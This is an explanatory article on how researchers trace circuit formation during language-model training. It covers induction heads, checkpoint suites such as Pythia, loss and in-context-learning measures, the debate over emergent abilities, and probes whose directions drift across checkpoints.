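# How researchers trace the formation of circuits during neural network training

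## What does it mean for a circuit to form, and how can it be watched?

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The weights start random. Training feeds the network a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. Each shift is called a step. Most research on how networks develop is about language models, which receive a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learn to give a high probability to the token that comes next.

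A circuit is a small group of parts in a neural network that together carry out a recognisable computation. Researchers find circuits, which nobody programmed, by taking trained models apart. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of circuits, mostly in finished models. A younger branch, developmental interpretability, is the study of how they form during training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares the older work to anatomy and the newer to embryology.

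### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, a list of 768 numbers in a small model and of several thousand in a larger one. This running vector is the residual stream. It begins as a learned vector for the token itself, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

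$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $h'_k$ is the stream after layer $k$'s attention has made its addition. Since the whole thing is a sum, a researcher can remove one term, or swap it for another, and see what changes downstream. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding or readout, turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

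Attention heads move information between positions. A head uses the residual stream to compute a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and each earlier one. The query represents what information to look for, each key represents what information its position contains, and each value is the information to be moved. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight its position gets. The head then adds the weighted mix of values to the current position's stream. In "She liked the marinated lamb", a head can move information from "marinated" to "lamb", which shows that the lamb is food and not an animal.

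An MLP block works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and each number that $\sigma$ produces is the activation of one neuron. It is fair to call a neuron a neuron for blue if it is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and pushes the output towards blue things when someone increases its activation by hand.

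Few neurons respond to only one property of the input. Many respond to several unrelated ones, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for a property. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a chat model more likely to refuse a request when it is added. The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores many more features than its vectors have dimensions. A flat sheet has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three arrows 120 degrees apart if some interference between them is tolerable. In thousands of dimensions, there is room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis, and they cite work in which neurons came out mixed even though there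 were enough of them to give each feature its own.

### A circuit made of two heads

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of some components or features and the connections along which information flows between them. The best-studied circuit completes repeated patterns, so given the tokens A B C A B, it predicts C.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and adds a record of which token stood there. The stream at C now holds "C" and also "preceded by B".
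2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second B forms a query that matches any position preceded by B. The key at C's position fits, so the attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it has found into the stream at the second B, and the readout gives C a high score.

This works whatever A, B and C are, so the same two heads will complete a made-up surname that appeared once, a page earlier.

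The circuit needs two layers, at least in an ordinary transformer. In a single layer, the key at C's position is computed from C alone, so it carries no information about the B before it. Kendiukhov describes what small models with attention but no MLP blocks can learn at each depth. A model with no attention layer can learn only which token tends to follow which. One attention layer adds patterns with a gap in them, such as "A … B C". A second layer is needed for one head to use another head's output.

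### Three events under one name

When we say that the induction circuit "forms" during training, we could be referring to any of three events. One is that the parts take on their roles, with one head learning to attend one position back and another learning to raise the score of whatever token it attends to. Another is that the parts become connected, so that the second head's keys pick up the record that the first head writes. The third is that the output comes to depend on the pair, so that removing either head makes the model worse at predicting C.

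Each event needs its own measurement. Attention patterns show a head's role. Researchers can test whether two heads are connected by disturbing the signal from the first to the second and checking whether the second still attends to its target. Ablation, which removes a component's contribution, shows whether the model depends on that component. Course material from Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, teaches students to expect the pieces to form first and their composition last, and to track how readable a concept is separately from how necessary a component is. This advice is more a reasonable rule of thumb than a finding.

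There is better evidence that a model's output can lag behind its internals. In grokking, where a small network memorises its training examples and only much later generalises, Barez and colleagues describe a generalising circuit that grows steadily while the model still answers from memory. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found a simpler lag in an ordinary language model. They gave the words "The keys to the cabinet" to an early training checkpoint of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. It ranked "is" above "are" as the next word. When they decoded the same final vector with the readout from the end of training, "are" ranked higher. So the vector already carried the number of the subject, but the early readout did not yet turn it into the right verb.

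The early model did not have the final readout, so this result shows that the information was available but not whether the early model used it. Still, the result undermines the common shortcut of dating a circuit to when the model first gives the right answer.

### Saved copies

Training overwrites the weights at every step, so earlier weights are lost unless somebody saves them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. To watch a circuit form, a researcher loads a series of checkpoints, runs the same inputs through each, takes the same measurement and plots it against training time.

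In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes a small case from start to finish, in which Pythia-14M learned to tell apart the senses of words like "lamb". Around step 1,000, the model's representations began to separate the senses. At about the same time, two of the four heads in the third layer started attending from the ambiguous word to the cue (such as "marinated"). Timing alone is weak evidence that the heads caused the separation, so Trott and a co-author ablated them at every checkpoint. This made no difference early in training. Later, it hurt performance more than ablating other heads did, but it never eliminated the ability. In larger models, other heads could compensate for much of the loss.

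The checkpoint at step 0, before any learning, is a useful baseline. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that some interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features), produce plausible-looking results on networks with random weights. If a measurement finds as much structure at step 0 as at the end of training, the training did not produce that structure.

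Researchers who want their own checkpoints have to pay for a training run, so most studies rely on a few public suites. The most widely used is Pythia, a family of English-language models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, taken at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps to step 143,000. According to *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the family, no earlier suite combined intermediate checkpoints with a single data order for all models and a record of the text each checkpoint had been trained on. Some sizes also come in several versions that differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses nine such runs to test whether a pattern results from the training recipe or from chance in one run.

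The Allen Institute for AI publishes the OLMo models, along with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of the MLP blocks. The public checkpoints for OLMo 2 7B begin at step 150. For its 2025 successor, Olmo 3, He and colleagues found no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000. The later checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) run to step 1,413,814 of the first stage and continue through two further stages. SmolLM3, also from 2025, has a checkpoint every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens. The newest of these models is Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, trained on AMD chips. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces weights from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Weights saved stage by stage can show what a stage changed, but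 dating an event within pretraining requires more closely spaced checkpoints.

The 2023 record is still the richest of these for the first thousand training steps, so much of what researchers know about early circuit formation comes from models that are small and old by current standards.

### What falls between two checkpoints

Tokens are a safer unit than steps for comparing training progress across model suites, because batch sizes differ. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) includes the Parc-Pythia models in its comparison. They train on about half a million tokens per step, so by step 4,000 they have seen roughly as many tokens as the Pythia models have by step 1,000.

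The model card *pythia 70m* lists a batch size of 2,097,152 tokens, so 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens. An event that lasts 2.5 billion tokens is therefore 1.19 times as long as the 1,000-step gap between checkpoints in the later part of the run. Such an event always contains at least one checkpoint there, and if it starts at a random point, it contains a second about 19 per cent of the time.

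There is a real event of that length. Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, reported in 2022 that induction heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models they studied. Those were not Pythia models, but laying the window over Pythia's grid is instructive:

| Pythia checkpoint | Tokens seen | Position in the window |
|---|---|---|
| Step 512 | 1.07 billion | before |
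| Step 1,000 | 2.10 billion | before |
| Step 2,000 | 4.19 billion | inside |
| Step 3,000 | 6.29 billion | after |

Putting three events in order requires a checkpoint between the first and second and another between the second and third, but here only one checkpoint falls between the events. It might show the attention pattern nearly complete and the ablation effect barely begun, but a single point would only hint at the order. A curve through these four checkpoints will also look like a sudden jump whether the change took 2 billion tokens or 200 million.

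Coarser sampling will probably miss a short event. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares several model families at intervals of about 20 billion tokens. That is adequate for its question, the order in which skills appear over a trillion tokens, but there is only a one in eight chance that a sample would fall within an event lasting 2.5 billion tokens. With SmolLM3's spacing, the chance is about one in 38.

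Saving checkpoints more often would help, but storage limits how often researchers can do so. They usually compromise by saving frequently early in training, when models change fastest, and less often afterwards. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses this schedule for its own runs. The approach is sensible, but it can miss rapid changes late in training.

### The argument over studying training at all

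A finished model is easier to study than a series of training checkpoints, which has gaps, so researchers need a reason to look at training. Naomi Saphra gave one in 2023. She argued, in Barez and colleagues' summary, that anyone who examines only the final checkpoint risks mistaking what a structure does or where it came from. The advice that followed was to repeat any analysis of the final model on several earlier checkpoints, since the extra effort is small. A commenter quotes this advice beneath *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), a post that set out a research programme of that name.

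Class-selective neurons show how studying only a network's final weights can mislead researchers. In image classifiers, some neurons respond to a single category, and they seemed like a natural place to start interpreting the network. Then researchers found that this selectivity damaged performance. Biderman and colleagues describe a later study of training which explained that the selective neurons were left over from an early phase, something researchers could not have seen from the final weights alone.

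Biderman and colleagues go further than Saphra. They argue that most work on circuits describes what a model computes without explaining why training produced that computation, and that developers patch bad behaviour afterwards instead of finding its cause. They judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, redirect a run that is going wrong and, eventually, design a procedure that yields the property they want. Their best example of prediction is the scaling law, which forecasts a model's overall error from its size and computing budget. Nothing comparable exists for circuits. Barez and colleagues concede that nearly all the cases in which an internal change preceded a behavioural one were found in hindsight. The advocates also overlap, since Saphra, Barez and Biderman are co-authors of both 2026 papers, and Biderman works at EleutherAI, which made Pythia.

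Hoogland and colleagues listed ways their own programme might fail. It looks for phase transitions, which are large changes within a short stretch of training. Perhaps few important structures form that way, or transitions are so frequent that nobody can sort through them. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures might be too isolated to add up to an account of the whole model.

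Biderman and colleagues also report four positions opposed to theirs. One is that engineering is enough, because large experiments, benchmarks and later fixes have worked so far. They agree that this approach has worked, but reply that a fix found at one scale gives little guidance at the next. Others think networks are too complex, or training too random, for any theory. Biderman and colleagues answer that approximate regularities already predict some things, and that genetics and thermodynamics use statistics to handle randomness. This second reply is more convincing because it points to predictions that came true.

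More recently, some people have argued that AI systems should do the research, even if humans can't follow the results, as long as it produces better models. Critics reply that this confuses optimisation with understanding and leaves failures as hard to understand as before, but that argument will persuade only people who already wanted to understand the models.

The last objection, from people who work on safety, is that models are in use now and their harm needs reducing now, by whatever works after training. Biderman and colleagues accept that such measures are often necessary but want to supplement them. They cite work by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered text and, according to Barez and colleagues, removed knowledge that serves as a proxy for biological hazards. This is a good example of acting during training instead of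 after it, but filtering text doesn't require watching a circuit form, so it supports studying training in general more than tracing circuits.

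## What can be learned from behaviour alone?

The easiest way to follow a training run is to give every checkpoint the same text and record the probabilities it outputs. Researchers can do this without a theory of the mechanism, and the same measurements work on any kind of language model. These measurements range from a single number for all text to a separate curve for each token.

### The loss curve and its slope

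The loss on a single token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if $p$ is one half, and 4.61 nats if $p$ is 1 per cent. The training loss curve shows the average loss over many tokens. It falls fast at first and then more and more slowly, so a change in its slope is easier to spot than a change in its height.

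Suppose the loss falls by 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 nats over five equal stretches of training. The loss curve flattens at first, then briefly becomes steeper in the fourth stretch, which creates a bump. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found just one such bump in their models, during the same early window when induction heads form. Their one-layer model, which cannot build the induction circuit, had no bump.

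Few changes during training are large enough to be visible in the overall loss curve. A model can learn to add, for example, without visibly changing the curve. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability the model assigns to those answers rises from 1 per cent to near certainty, the average loss falls by less than 0.0005 nats.

### A score for learning from context

To see a particular ability, researchers compare losses that should differ only if the model has it. The best-known example measures in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues define the in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Here it is with made-up numbers for three checkpoints:

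| Checkpoint | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.50 | 4.40 | −0.10 |
| B | 3.60 | 3.20 | −0.40 |
| C | 2.70 | 2.30 | −0.40 |

At checkpoint A, another 450 tokens of context barely lower the loss. At B they lower it by 0.40 nats, so the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$) late in a text as it does early on. A more negative score means better use of context, but Olsson and colleagues flip the sign when they report their results, so the score rises in their graphs. It rises from under 0.15 nats before the window to about 0.4 after it, then stays there for the rest of training, at much the same level in models of very different sizes. They chose positions 50 and 500 somewhat arbitrarily and found that other choices showed the same pattern.

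Checkpoints B and C have the same score, although C predicts much better at both positions. Olsson and colleagues warn that a constant score does not necessarily mean the mechanism is unchanged. Reducing a lower starting loss by 0.4 nats is probably harder, so the model may have developed additional mechanisms to do it.

### Benchmarks, and the same run ten times over

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Researchers usually report it once, for the finished model, but they can also compute it at each checkpoint. The fullest study of this kind, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), added nine training runs to the original at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten runs per size. The random seed changes both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches, so differences between runs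 reflect the combined effect of the two.

On four of the eight benchmarks, no model did better than guessing, so those benchmarks can't show when an ability formed. On the easier ones, such as the science questions in ARC (Easy) and SciQ, answers stopped being random around step 1,000, whatever the model's size or seed. That step comes at about 2 billion tokens, close to the start of the window in which induction heads form. Van der Wal and colleagues also cite Tigges and colleagues, who saw several other circuits appear in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens.

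The agreement between seeds is impressive, but the measurements were sparse. To save computing time, van der Wal and colleagues tested steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000 and then every 10,000th step, so two seeds could have learned something several thousand steps apart and still appeared to learn it at the same time. Two of the fifty runs, both at 410 million parameters, were clear outliers and had sudden spikes in their training loss. The problem was visible in a statistical model of their weights (a hidden Markov model) well before it was visible in their accuracy.

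Accuracy can also mislead in ways that only show up when researchers compare individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models trained from two different seeds gave the same answer, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 as the models improved. They suspect that early models all settle on the same wrong answer. Later in training, between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy dropped at every size except the largest. They attribute the drop to the vectors in small models having too few dimensions for the readout they feed, so a falling score need not mean that a circuit has broken.

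Narrower tests can detect earlier changes. The models began to learn gender agreement (preferring "Anna blamed herself" to "Anna blamed himself") between steps 100 and 1,000. During the same period, they suddenly became strongly biased towards male words. An average score on science questions would not show either change.

### Comparing the model with simple word counts

Researchers can ask which simpler predictor a model resembles, instead of marking its predictions right or wrong. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability from how often it followed the previous $n-1$ words in a body of text. After "on the", the unigram probability of "table" is how common the word is overall. The bigram probability is how often "table" follows "the", and the trigram probability is how often it follows "on the". Researchers calculate these probabilities from the language model's training text, then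 correlate the n-gram log-probabilities of many test words with the log-probabilities that each checkpoint assigns to the same words.

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that models first overfit to unigrams and then to bigrams. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the sequence to 5-grams. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen then tested it on 1,418 checkpoints in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, using words in sentences that none of the models had seen. In model after model, the predictions' correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, followed by bigrams, trigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. Each peak marks when the predictions most resembled those of an n-gram model, but no model ever became a bigram model. As predictions moved towards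 longer n-grams, they moved away from shorter ones, and they moved further in larger models.

The resemblance is very strong at first. Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from three quantities: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to the words around it. At the unigram peak, these accounted for 86 to 98 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. The figure then fell, but never below half. It fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, when they were already beating the smaller ones on benchmarks. The variation left unexplained late in training is therefore a reasonable place to look for more complex mechanisms.

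The order of the stages is more dependable than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally went through the stages earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models the smaller one went through them first. Counting in tokens instead of steps didn't line the stages up any better, because models with smaller batches than Pythia's generally reached the stages in fewer steps, and so in even fewer tokens. Researchers therefore have to measure the timing of the bigram peak separately for each suite.

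### One token at a time

Loss averaged over a million tokens can change smoothly even if no single token has a smooth loss curve. Olsson and colleagues gave an early example using the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Over the induction window, their model became much better at completing "The Durs" with "leys", because the name had already appeared. It became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before. A head that copies whatever came next last time should cause both changes. The rise in loss on "Potter" is especially useful evidence because general improvement would not cause it.

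Chang and colleagues turned this kind of observation into a systematic method, building on earlier curves from Xia and colleagues. They trained five models of 124 million parameters with different seeds and differently shuffled text, and saved 222 checkpoints from each. They then drew ten tokens from each of 100,000 held-out sequences and recorded the loss on each of these million tokens at every checkpoint. They fitted a smoothed line to each token's loss curve and defined the token's age of acquisition as the point where the line gets halfway from the loss of random guessing to the line's minimum.

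Loss dropped suddenly for many tokens and rose suddenly for some. These changes were surprisingly repeatable. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93 per cent of other tokens. Chang and colleagues argue that, because the text came in a different order in each of the five runs, a jump that comes at the same point in all of them can't be due to the examples just before it. Something about the state of the model must have made the jump possible, which suggests that some abilities can't develop until others have. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the prerequisite, and the runs also shared an optimiser and its settings, which could have synchronised some of the changes.

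Token frequency accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in age of acquisition. But some very unlikely tokens appeared to be learned extremely early. Chang and colleagues inspected 122 of them and found that 89 per cent had reached their lowest loss within the first 1,000 steps and then fluctuated or got worse, and 96 per cent never improved on random guessing by more than 5 per cent. Age of acquisition marks the halfway point of a token's improvement, however small, so it means little unless the final loss is also low.

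### Splitting a smooth curve into its parts

Even a single token's loss can combine several kinds of learning. Predicting a digit in a sum requires knowing which column it belongs to and whether to carry a 1. If the model learns these at different times, two steep drops in loss may appear as one gentle slope. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA (projection oriented loss change allocation), a method for separating these kinds of learning. POLCA tracks loss but also needs the model's weights and gradients, so it is not purely behavioural.

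Researchers can treat training as movement through a space with one dimension for each weight, and work out how much movement in each direction changed the loss on each token.

1. At intervals during training, compute the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply. Keep the top ones, each at right angles to those already kept.
2. For each token and each direction, estimate how much the movement between two neighbouring checkpoints changed that token's loss.
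3. Discard directions along which the average loss rose over training, since these mostly reflect the weights bouncing back and forth. For each remaining direction, drop the tokens whose loss rose along it.
4. Add up the estimated changes over time, which gives each token a separate loss curve for each direction.
5. Within each direction, group tokens whose curves have similar shapes, and inspect what the tokens in a group have in common.

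For a token $x$ and a direction $b$, the estimate in the second step is

$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_b(x)\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle^2$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at checkpoint $t$. The first product multiplies the slope of the token's loss along $b$ by the distance the weights moved along $b$. The last term corrects for curvature, $\lambda_b(x)$, which Kangaslahti and colleagues approximate from the whole dataset because computing it separately for every token would cost too much.

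Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −2.0 along one direction and the weights move 0.05 that way. Ignoring curvature, this lowers the loss by 0.10. Along another direction, the slope is +1.0 and the weights move 0.08, which raises the loss by 0.08. The ordinary loss curve falls by only 0.02 and looks nearly flat, even though two larger changes took place.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit column but not by whether they involved a carry. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51 per cent of tokens involved one. The highest share was 97 per cent with POLCA and 79 per cent with an older method that splits the loss by individual weights instead of by directions. These figures describe only each method's best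 group, but the gap is wide, and the labels are reliable because arithmetic determines which sums need a carry.

They also report that 35.5 per cent of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had already levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. This figure doesn't show that the breakthroughs were abrupt, because their formula finds the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a moment. It does show that learning continued without being visible in the ordinary loss. The evidence for abruptness is the shape of the plotted curves.

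In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" following the first clause of a sentence. The labels came partly from the researchers' reading of the examples, so wishful interpretation is a greater risk. POLCA is difficult to scale up because it needs frequent checkpoints and a compute-intensive calculation of curvature. The researchers did not try it on a larger model in this study.

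### Is the jump in the model or in the metric?

When researchers date a circuit by a jump in behaviour, the metric may have produced the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues argued this in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make abilities seem to appear suddenly, while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the dispute in these terms, contrasting leaps in accuracy with a smooth curve in the underlying loss.

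The argument was about model size, but it applies just as well to checkpoints. Suppose a test has ten-token answers and counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Probability per token | Exact-match accuracy | Loss on the whole answer (nats) |
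|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 6.93 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 5.11 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3.57 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2.23 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.10 |

If each row is a checkpoint, the probability per token rises by about ten points from one checkpoint to the next, and the loss falls steadily. Exact-match accuracy rises by half a point between the first two checkpoints and by more than 55 points between the last two. On a test with 100 questions, the first two checkpoints would most likely score zero. A researcher who saw only the accuracy graph would conclude that the ability appeared near the end, even though half the improvement in per-token probability came before accuracy reached 5 per cent.

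This artefact explains some jumps, but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. The last two measures are continuous, yet they still improved abruptly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The ten-token arithmetic can't explain this, because each answer is a single choice.

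*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained from different random seeds. It scores each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure that has no threshold. Addition models that differed only in their seed still fell into separate clusters on problems of unfamiliar length. This is evidence that runs reach distinct outcomes, but not that any single run changes suddenly. Taking the worst token is also a nonlinear operation, so a defender of Schaeffer and colleagues could object to the measure.

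Smooth metrics can also have faults. Schaeffer and colleagues used one called token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must change to correct an answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, the answer is one token away from correct but off by 7,000. The distance could fall steadily because a model gets more digits right, without any better grasp of addition.

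For research on circuits, the most persuasive counterexample is the in-context learning score. It is a difference between two average losses, so it doesn't involve thresholds or long answers, yet it more than doubled within 2.5 billion tokens and then stopped growing. Chang and colleagues also found sudden changes in a continuous measure, the loss on single tokens. Plotting a continuous measure beside accuracy is sensible, and so is checking the horizontal axis. A logarithmic axis can make a slow late change look steep, because it gives the 90,000 steps from 10,000 to 100,000 the same width as the 9,000 from 1,000 to 10,000.

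### One behaviour, two mechanisms

A continuous measure taken at closely spaced checkpoints can show accurately when behaviour changes, but different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model starts to predict "York" after "New". It may have learned how often the two words go together, or it may be copying from an earlier "New York" in the same text. Chang and colleagues note that a token in their own curves could have the same loss at two points in training for different reasons, first because it is common and later because the model has used the context.

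Well-chosen inputs can narrow the possible explanations for a model's behaviour. If the text consists of random tokens repeated once, word frequencies from training don't help, so a model that predicts the second half must be using the first. This shows that the model copies, but not how. Michaelov and colleagues found their n-gram stages in transformers and also in Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that pass information along in a running state instead of through attention heads. When they trained all three on the same text in the same order, the probabilities for individual words correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards, across both architectures and seeds.

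Even within one transformer, two changes that happen at the same point in training can have more than one explanation. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the underlying change in their window might be the model learning to make its layers work together at all. This would allow induction heads to form, along with other mechanisms that improve the use of context, and the in-context learning score would jump at the same moment whichever of them contributed most to the improvement.

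## What does the residual stream reveal?

Researchers can't use behaviour to distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same predictions, so they look inside the model at the vectors in the residual stream. They train small classifiers on these vectors, decode them into words, or describe the shape that many vectors form together.

### A new probe at every checkpoint

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ from an activation vector $h$ and classifies the word as a noun if the result is positive. To find $w$ and $b$, the researcher runs labelled sentences through one checkpoint, collects the vectors at one layer, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The model's weights don't change. Training a new probe at every checkpoint shows how well the property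 can be predicted at each stage of the model's training.

*Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) probes RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words, at different points in training. The researchers trained their own copy for a million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints. For grammatical labels such as part of speech, 97 per cent of the improvement came in the first 20 per cent of training. Most tests of facts and common sense needed more than half of training to reach 97 per cent of their best score, and many reasoning tests barely improved.

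The difference in speed between grammar and facts is probably real, even though Liu and colleagues tested grammar with probes and facts with fill-in-the-blank questions. They also tested grammar through the model's output, by checking whether it gave "Aaron broke the unicycle" a higher probability than "Aaron broken the unicycle". Most of those scores rose just as fast as the probes' scores.

Models learn grammar so early in training that ordinary checkpoints can miss it. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) studied a public set of BERT models whose first trained checkpoint was at step 20,000 of 2 million. By then, the models had almost nothing left to gain on many of the study's nine tasks. The researchers trained 29 earlier checkpoints for each of five seeds and found the steepest gains between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

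A probe can score highly even if the model has learned nothing, because the probe can memorise which label goes with which word. "Dog", for example, is nearly always a noun. One safeguard is a control task, which gives every word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can only learn those labels by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In a hypothetical case, if real accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent between two checkpoints while control accuracy falls from 84 to 70, selectivity rises from 6 points to 22, even though the curve for real accuracy looks almost flat.

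Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used a different safeguard, which charges the probe for its own complexity. They computed the number of bits someone would need to transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the vectors:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{x,y}\log_2 p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\gamma)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels the probe is unsure about. The second is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, which grows as its weights $\beta$ depart from a simple default $\gamma$. A probe that memorises has a low first term but a high second term. The baseline for each result is a probe on the untrained model at step 0.

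*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), the earliest study of this kind, found retrained classifiers almost useless for tracking training. Saphra and Lopez trained a two-layer LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time, for 50 passes over 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. Classifiers retrained after each pass scored about the same throughout, although the model's vectors and loss were changing. But they took the first measurement after a whole pass, and parts of speech may already have been easy to read from the vectors by then.

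Saphra and Lopez trained separate networks to predict the next word's tag, and measured how strongly the language model's vectors correlated with those networks' vectors. Part of speech showed up early in training and topic later. The evidence on topic is weaker, because the language model's correlation with the topic network stayed below its correlation with a network trained on shuffled topic labels.

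### Why an old probe stops working

The directions move during training, so reusing one probe at every checkpoint would save compute but could give misleading results. Suppose a model stores grammatical number along the first of two axes, with plural nouns at $(1, 0)$ and singular ones at $(-1, 0)$. A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ separates them perfectly. If a later checkpoint stores the same distinction along the second axis, the old probe gives every noun a score of zero. More generally, when a direction that was aligned with $w$ turns by an angle $\theta$, the score is multiplied by $\cos\theta$, so a turn of 60 degrees halves it.

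If every component that writes to the residual stream rotates its output, and every component that reads from the stream rotates its input to match, the model's predictions stay the same, apart from some details of rescaling. The training loss therefore does little to keep a direction fixed.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all six pairs of models tested. The information was still there. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the earlier and later versions of the model, paired up the vectors and fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) from one set to the other. This restored the old probes in all nine cases without any new labels. A pure rotation recovered only about half of what the probes had lost, so the space had also stretched or sheared.

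*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result for Pythia-70M. A description of layer 3 explained 91 per cent of the variance (a score of 0.91) at the checkpoint it was fitted on. When it was carried over from step 3,000 to step 143,000, it scored −0.86, worse than guessing the average vector every time. Rotating the space first raised the score to 0.73. In a small model trained on nested brackets, the equivalent scores stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 from step 30,000 to step 58,000 without any rotation, so drift depends heavily on the model and the period of training.

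*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on a base model still worked after distillation or instruction tuning had rotated its representations by 17 to 35 degrees. Movement perpendicular to a probe's weight vector doesn't change its output. Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, *Capsule Lens* (2026) measured cosine distances of 0.018 to 0.033 at one layer, equivalent to rotations of about 11 to 15 degrees. Old probes are most likely to fail during pretraining from random weights.

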